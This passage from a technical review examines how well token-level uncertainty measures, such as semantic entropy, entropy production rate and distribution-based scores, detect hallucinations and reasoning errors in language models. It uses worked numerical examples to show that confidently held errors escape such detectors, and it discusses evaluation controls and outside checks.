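If all five answers in the earlier example had named Sydney, the semantic entropy would be 0, the same as if all five had named Canberra. A model that gives a particular answer 95% of the time has a 77% chance of giving it in all five samples, whether that answer is right or wrong. Entropy depends on how the probability is divided among the answers, not on which answer is right. Drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of that division.

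The other methods can also miss a misconception that the model has learned firmly enough to repeat after every step. Answer entropy need not rise anywhere in the chain, the answer token can have a probability near 1, and there may be no hedging to count. Having the model check its answer may not help either, because it may repeat the same mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, when asked which protein a cancer drug acts on, a model named the right variant in some samples and a different one in others. They say that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong because of errors in its training data or systematic failures of reasoning. They conclude that confabulations are a major category of error, since semantic entropy outperformed methods that can in principle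 detect other kinds too.

That conclusion may not carry over to current reasoning models. Reinforcement learning can concentrate probability on fewer chains of reasoning, which could turn some arbitrary errors into repeated ones. The training could also eliminate errors, and the studies of agreement don't separate the two effects.

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) try to add information that semantic entropy lacks. They group answers by meaning but score them with logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion depends only on differences between logits, so adding 10 to all of them would leave every probability unchanged. Logits can therefore differ even when the probabilities are identical. They report significantly better detection of hallucinations. But a model could also produce high logits for a misconception it saw often in training,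 so the method can help with consistent errors only when their logits differ from those for facts.

### What models learn about their own accuracy

Training on right and wrong answers might help with this problem, because it shows the model which of its firm beliefs are false. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) tested what models learn from such training. Ten open models were trained to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without a chain of thought.

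The researchers compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the options and $M$ is their number. If a model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three options 0.01 each, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. A prediction close to 0.88 would show that the model is reporting its consistency and missing its error.

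Training clearly improved the predictions. On topics absent from training, their average correlation with accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models stated before training. (The trained predictions came from an added readout of the model's internal activations, so the two figures also differ in method.)

However, the predictions often followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On new arithmetic problems, which were much more like the training problems, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

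The researchers then tested every model on all the question sets. For models trained on arithmetic, predictions tracked accuracy on other arithmetic problems but followed consistency more closely on science and medicine. Likewise, the less an individual question resembled the training questions, the closer the prediction was to consistency. A model seems to learn where it tends to be right in its training domain and to rely elsewhere on how concentrated its answers are.

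Consistency is a sensible fallback, because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent. It also generalizes to unfamiliar questions, since a model has some distribution over answers to any question. Yax and colleagues argue that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with nothing internal to distinguish them. Their experiments make this plausible but don't prove it, because they cover small models and direct factual answers. A reasoning chain could sometimes expose a false belief by leading to a contradiction. Still, their claim would fit the smaller improvements that RLCR and DCPO achieved outside mathematics, where training gave the models less chance to learn which confident answers were wrong.

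## Using token uncertainty to detect hallucinations

If nothing inside a model distinguishes a firm false belief from a true one, a detector built on the model's probabilities will miss some errors. It may still be worth running, because it takes almost no extra computation once the model has written its answer. Kang and colleagues describe the usual detector, which flags an output as a possible hallucination when a chosen measure of uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. How well this works depends on what the flags are used for.

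### Ranking, flagging, locating and certifying

Evidence is mixed on using token uncertainty to rank several chains for the same question and keep the best. DeepConf's filter raised accuracy in most tests, but Mallappa's audit of a small model found no reliable signal beyond chain length.

The best-supported use of token uncertainty is flagging doubtful answers across many different questions, where AUROCs are mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Part of this performance comes from differences in question difficulty, but knowing which questions were hard still helps people decide which answers to double-check.

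Locating the wrong step is harder because, although entropy rises at first errors on average, the values for right and wrong steps overlap heavily. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tried to find individual hallucinated tokens using the entropy of TinyLlama, a small open model that hadn't written the text. This gave an AUROC of 0.551, barely better than guessing. A network trained to combine several signals across the sequence reached about 0.84.

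Certifying an answer as safe is the most demanding use of token uncertainty, because it requires that almost none of the answers that pass are wrong. A high AUROC doesn't establish this, since a small group of very confident errors barely lowers the score.

### A detector on 1,000 answers

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. In 60 of the wrong answers, the model is as certain as in its most confident right answers, so a detector based on token uncertainty can't separate the two. The detector flags 80% of the other 140 errors and 15% of the 800 right answers.

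| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 112 | 88 |
| Right answers | 120 | 680 |

The detector catches 112 of the 200 errors, or 56%. Of the 232 answers it flags, 48% are wrong, and the other 120 are right answers that have to be rechecked. Of the 768 answers it doesn't flag, 88 are still wrong. The detector is a useful filter because that error rate is 11.5%, compared with 20% for all the answers.

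The result depends heavily on how many of the errors the model makes with high confidence. In the next table, the detector still flags 80% of the other errors and 15% of the right answers.

| Confident errors among the 200 | Errors caught | Flags that are correct | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 57% | 5.6% |
| 30 | 68% | 53% | 8.6% |
| 60 | 56% | 48% | 11.5% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 15.0% |
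| 140 | 24% | 29% | 18.3% |

Simhi and colleagues found that this share ranged from 9% to 43% on short factual questions, using a loose threshold for confidence. Nobody has a comparable figure for long reasoning chains, so we don't know which row applies to a reasoning model.

Lowering the threshold so the detector flags more answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the detector has to flag 40% of the right answers to catch all 140 hesitant errors, and the 60 confident errors have the same spread of scores as the 400 most confident right answers.

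| Right answers flagged | Errors caught | Unflagged answers | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 112 | 768 | 11.5% |
| 40% | 140 | 540 | 11.1% |
| 50% | 140 | 460 | 13.0% |
| 75% | 170 | 230 | 13.0% |

Between the second and third rows, the detector flags another 80 right answers and no errors, so the error rate among the unflagged answers rises. After that, it does no better than picking at random from the confident answers, of which 400 are right and 60 are wrong. To catch 30 of those errors, it also flags 200 more right answers, and the error rate among the unflagged answers doesn't change.

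The share of flags that are correct also depends on the overall error rate. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, and the detector flagged the same proportions of wrong and right answers, it would flag 28 errors and about 142 right answers. Only 16% of its flags would then be correct, although its AUROC would be unchanged.

*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports results for 2,000 model answers based on retrieved documents. Hallucinations appeared in 72% of the answers with high token entropy. Of the answers with low entropy, 94% were factually grounded and 6% were not. A stricter cutoff might have reduced that 6%, which is far too high for anyone who needs to certify answers.

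### Learning from token entropy

Two methods try to extract more from token entropy than its average. Moslonka and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, start with the average, which they call the entropy production rate (EPR). They compute it from the 15 most likely candidates at each position, since commercial services that provide token probabilities usually provide only the top few. The candidate at rank $k$ and position $t$ contributes $s_{k,t} = -p_{k,t}\log_2 p_{k,t}$ to the entropy. Their learned version, WEPR, gives each rank its own weight and also takes the largest contribution at each rank anywhere in the answer:

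$$\mathrm{WEPR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k s_{k,t}\Bigr) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k \max_t s_{k,t}.$$

Logistic regression fits the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to answers labeled right or wrong. The maximum is meant to detect a brief spike of uncertainty in an otherwise confident answer.

Moslonka and colleagues trained WEPR on TriviaQA and tested it with four open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. A language model labeled the answers, and people agreed with its labels for 95.7% of a sample. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method, measures agreement among ten sampled answers.

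| Test | SelfCheckGPT | EPR | WEPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| WebQuestions | 0.641 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Missing context in a financial report | 0.694 | 0.820 | 0.869 |

WEPR's AUROC fell by 15 points on WebQuestions, a different set of factual questions. EPR, which needs no training, fell by 12 points, so most of the drop came from the harder test rather than from weights that failed to transfer. But WEPR's lead over EPR shrank from 7 points to 4. In the third test, the models answered 50 questions about one 81-page report, with and without the relevant pages. The detector's task was to identify when the pages were missing, which is easier than identifying a wrong answer.

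All the answers were short. Moslonka and colleagues say that the signal might weaken over long reasoning, and the maximum terms are a specific reason to expect this. If 1% of positions have very high entropy for harmless reasons, an answer of ten tokens has about a 10% chance of including one. A chain of 1,000 tokens almost certainly includes several, so the maximum would be high for both right and wrong chains. The researchers also say that uncertainty about wording can cause false alarms, especially at the start of an answer, and that their method can't detect confident errors.

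Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, treat detection as a statistical test. They pool the token entropies from right answers and record $\hat F_0(h)$, the share of those entropies at or below $h$. A new answer with average entropy $\bar h$ and highest entropy $h_{\max}$ gets the score

$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})}.$$

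If the average is higher than 80% of the reference entropies and the maximum is higher than 98% of them, the score is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.98}$, or 0.89. A version that needs no labels builds the reference from all the answers, right and wrong, and works equally well.

The study tested ten models on eight question sets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. Pooled token entropies differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 72 of the 80, but the median Cohen's $d$ was only 0.19. If the entropies were normally distributed, a difference of that size would mean that a single token's entropy distinguishes right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.55.

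Villani and colleagues also report that the distributions still differed in all 80 combinations after they subtracted each distribution's average. They take this as evidence that the shape carries information that the average does not. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because many token entropies are close to 0, and subtracting a different average from each distribution moves these near-zero clusters apart, which creates a difference in shape.

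Across the eight datasets, the label-free score had an average AUROC of 0.665 for Llama-3-8B and 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.660 and 0.674 for average entropy alone. The published perplexity results match those for average entropy almost exactly, so perplexity was probably computed from entropy instead of surprisal. On GSM8K, the dataset closest to step-by-step reasoning, the label-free score did better than average entropy for Llama and worse for GPT-4o-mini. The reference was built from the same answers used for testing, but this probably inflates the results only a little because the reference is a single curve.

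Villani and colleagues prove that the test's error rates shrink exponentially as answers get longer, but the proof assumes that every token of a hallucinated answer comes from a different entropy distribution than the tokens of a right answer. A chain with one wrong step among eighty doesn't fit this assumption, because nearly all its tokens come from ordinary reasoning, and a longer chain only adds more of them. The answers in the experiments had at most 256 tokens, and the paper leaves long outputs to future work. It also says that no test can work if the two distributions are identical, which can happen when a model has learned incorrect data. The 60 confident errors in the example are of this type.

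### Changing the answer and keeping the reasoning

A detector that does well on long reasoning chains may be responding to the final answer instead of the reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu et al., 2026) proposes two controls. FORCE replaces the final answer of every chain with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. REMOVE deletes the lines that announce the answer. Each chain keeps its original label of correct or incorrect, so a detector that evaluates the reasoning should still be able to tell the two groups apart.

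They applied both controls to eight detectors, using five models and four problem sets. Each detector compared ten sampled chains per question, and none used token probabilities. The table shows AUROC for five of the detectors, averaged over the models.

| Detector | MATH-500, FORCE | MATH-500, REMOVE | GPQA-Diamond, FORCE | GPQA-Diamond, REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition of the answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
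| Semantic entropy (normalized) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RACE | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TRACT | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Answer repetition and semantic entropy fell to exactly 0.50 under FORCE for every model on every problem set, because they measure disagreement among answers and FORCE makes all the answers the same. They may still be good at flagging wrong answers in ordinary use, but success there would not be evidence about the reasoning.

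The results for RACE are more damaging, because it was designed to evaluate reasoning as well as answers. With Gemma-3-27B on GPQA-Diamond, its AUROC was 0.59 under REMOVE and 0.24 under FORCE, where it usually ranked wrong chains above right ones. A detector based on the similarity of sentence embeddings was much more stable on these two sets, but it performed little better than chance on GPQA-Diamond.

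TRACT, the researchers' own detector, combines simple text features such as words per step, whether hedging increases toward the end, the number of steps in the longest of the ten chains, and how much vocabulary the chains share. It ignores the lines that state the answer, so its stability is largely a result of its design, and its AUROC is better evidence. On a task of tracking swapped objects, the AUROC varied from 0.45 to 0.84 across models.

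Neither control changes the length of the reasoning much, so a detector that only counted tokens would pass both, and several of TRACT's features are closely related to length. The scores also come from comparing different questions, so difficulty could contribute. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the controls as necessary but not sufficient.

Token-based detectors have not yet been put through these tests, and FORCE would suit them badly. If the correct answer is 12, the model would give an inserted "12" a very low probability after a chain that leads to 15 and a high one after a chain that leads to 12. The surprisal of the inserted answer would separate wrong chains from right ones almost perfectly, but only because the experimenter had supplied the correct answer. REMOVE avoids this problem. Applied to DeepConf's tail score, it could show how much of the signal at the end of a chain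 comes from stating the answer.

### What a sound evaluation needs

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple statistics of response length often matched or beat more sophisticated hallucination detectors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of answers about chest X-rays, a model that used only length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding confidence, question type and one further variable raised it to 0.858. But on narrow questions with short answers, length alone had an AUROC of 0.449. Villani and colleagues also found that their score beat length in 85% of comparisons on mostly short answers. Because length works much better in some settings than in others, each study has to test it on its own data.

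There are several ways to check whether a hallucination detector is only picking up output length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports results separately for four ranges of output length. Its detector had an AUROC of at least 0.955 in each range, which length could not easily explain. In the longest tenth of the outputs, the AUROC was 0.865, but that group had only 31 examples. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests whether confidence in an answer's first token still correlates with length among equally correct answers. The correlation nearly vanished on one question set but remained as strong as −0.18 for one model on TriviaQA. Neither check replaces directly testing whether the detector and length together predict errors better than length alone.

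If a detector is meant to choose among attempts at a question, its evaluation should also compare chains for the same question. Moslonka and colleagues put all the answers to each question in either the training set or the test set. This prevents the detector from learning the test questions, but the AUROC is still computed over easy and hard questions together.

A single score also doesn't show which errors a detector finds. An evaluation should report how many confident errors the detector catches at a given rate of false alarms. For reasoning chains, it should also separate original mistakes from correct deductions that follow from them, which requires labels that distinguish the two. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a detector to mark wrong passages in mathematical answers, and its labeling rules include intermediate conclusions that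 pass an error on to later steps. Zhu and colleagues' judge left later steps unmarked if they followed correctly from a mistake. The same detector could therefore score quite differently under the two rules.

Some errors produce no tokens whose uncertainty can be measured. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) studied models that call outside software. In 311 of 4,147 recorded steps, the model should have made a call but didn't. The researchers left these steps out of the entropy comparison because there were no call tokens to measure. A missing case in a proof or an ignored condition in a word problem could raise the same difficulty.

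In their main experiment, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on ordinary tasks and then applied it to tasks under attack. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.695 to 0.431 under one attack, while the AUROC for the entropy of the call tokens rose from 0.736 to 0.758. Across all three models and four conditions, entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.711 and 0.819. This is evidence for untrained measures, although the difference from the probe was statistically significant only for that model under that attack. The calls are also short, structured text, more like answers than chains of reasoning.

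The uncertainty threshold may need to change even if AUROC stays the same, because reinforcement learning can raise a model's confidence in both right and wrong answers. A test on a new model or subject should therefore report what share of answers the old threshold flags and what share of errors it catches.

### Access to token probabilities

Many current commercial models withhold or restrict the token probabilities these methods need. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". The two strongest models it lists, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but a developer could at most run an entropy detector on the answers they give without reasoning.

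Anthropic's Claude models are no more accessible. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface use Claude. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and doesn't return the reasoning. Claude's own interface returns at most a summary of the reasoning, and many models omit even that by default. Claude Fable 5.2, dated November 9 in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), always has reasoning switched on.

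Outside users can't compute the perplexity of these systems' reasoning chains. They can run the visible text through an open model, but that measures how predictable a summary is to a different model. The weak result with TinyLlama suggests how much information this can lose. Users can still look at the model's stated confidence, the wording of its summary, or agreement among repeated answers, though checking agreement requires running the model several times. To get token uncertainty over the full chain, they need an open model that they can run themselves.

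### Checks from outside the model

Kang and colleagues consider it an advantage that uncertainty methods need no outside resources, but this is also why the methods miss confident errors. A calculator gives 24 × 7 = 168 whether the model gave the wrong answer "158" a probability of 0.15 or 0.99, so there is no reason to expect its errors to coincide with the model's.

A calculator checks only the arithmetic in each step, though. It would accept 158 / 2 = 79, the next line in the earlier example about pens, unless it had already caught the first mistake. It would also accept 3 × 3 = 9 in the problem about wolves and cougars, where the model should have multiplied by 12. That arithmetic is correct, but the model chose the wrong number, and finding that error requires checking the problem statement.

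A proof checker covers more because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so it rejects an invalid inference however confidently the model wrote it. But someone first has to translate the problem into a formal language, and the checker can't check whether the translation is faithful. If a model formalizes "average speed" as the average of the two speeds, a proof that the answer is 50 km/h will pass.

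Factual claims can be checked against a source. Checking an encyclopedia would reveal that the model was wrong to name the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal, even if all the model's samples agreed. But this only works with the right source. *Beyond the Context Window* examined 100 high-entropy failures and found that 67% came from retrieving a passage that was related to the question but contradicted the facts.

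Uncertainty can help decide which answers should get these more demanding checks. *Beyond the Context Window* uses high entropy to choose which answers to escalate. In the invented example, suppose an outside check finds three-quarters of all errors, whatever the model's confidence, and never rejects a right answer. Running it only on the 232 flagged answers confirms 84 errors and clears the right answers that were flagged, but leaves the 88 errors among the unflagged answers. Running it on the other 768 answers as well finds 66 of those 88 errors, which lowers the error rate from 11.5% among all unflagged answers to 3.1% among those that also pass the outside check.

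That takes more than four times as many checks. As a compromise, the operator can check all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. In this example, a thorough check of 100 unflagged answers would find about 11 errors, enough to show the operator that answers with low uncertainty can still be wrong.
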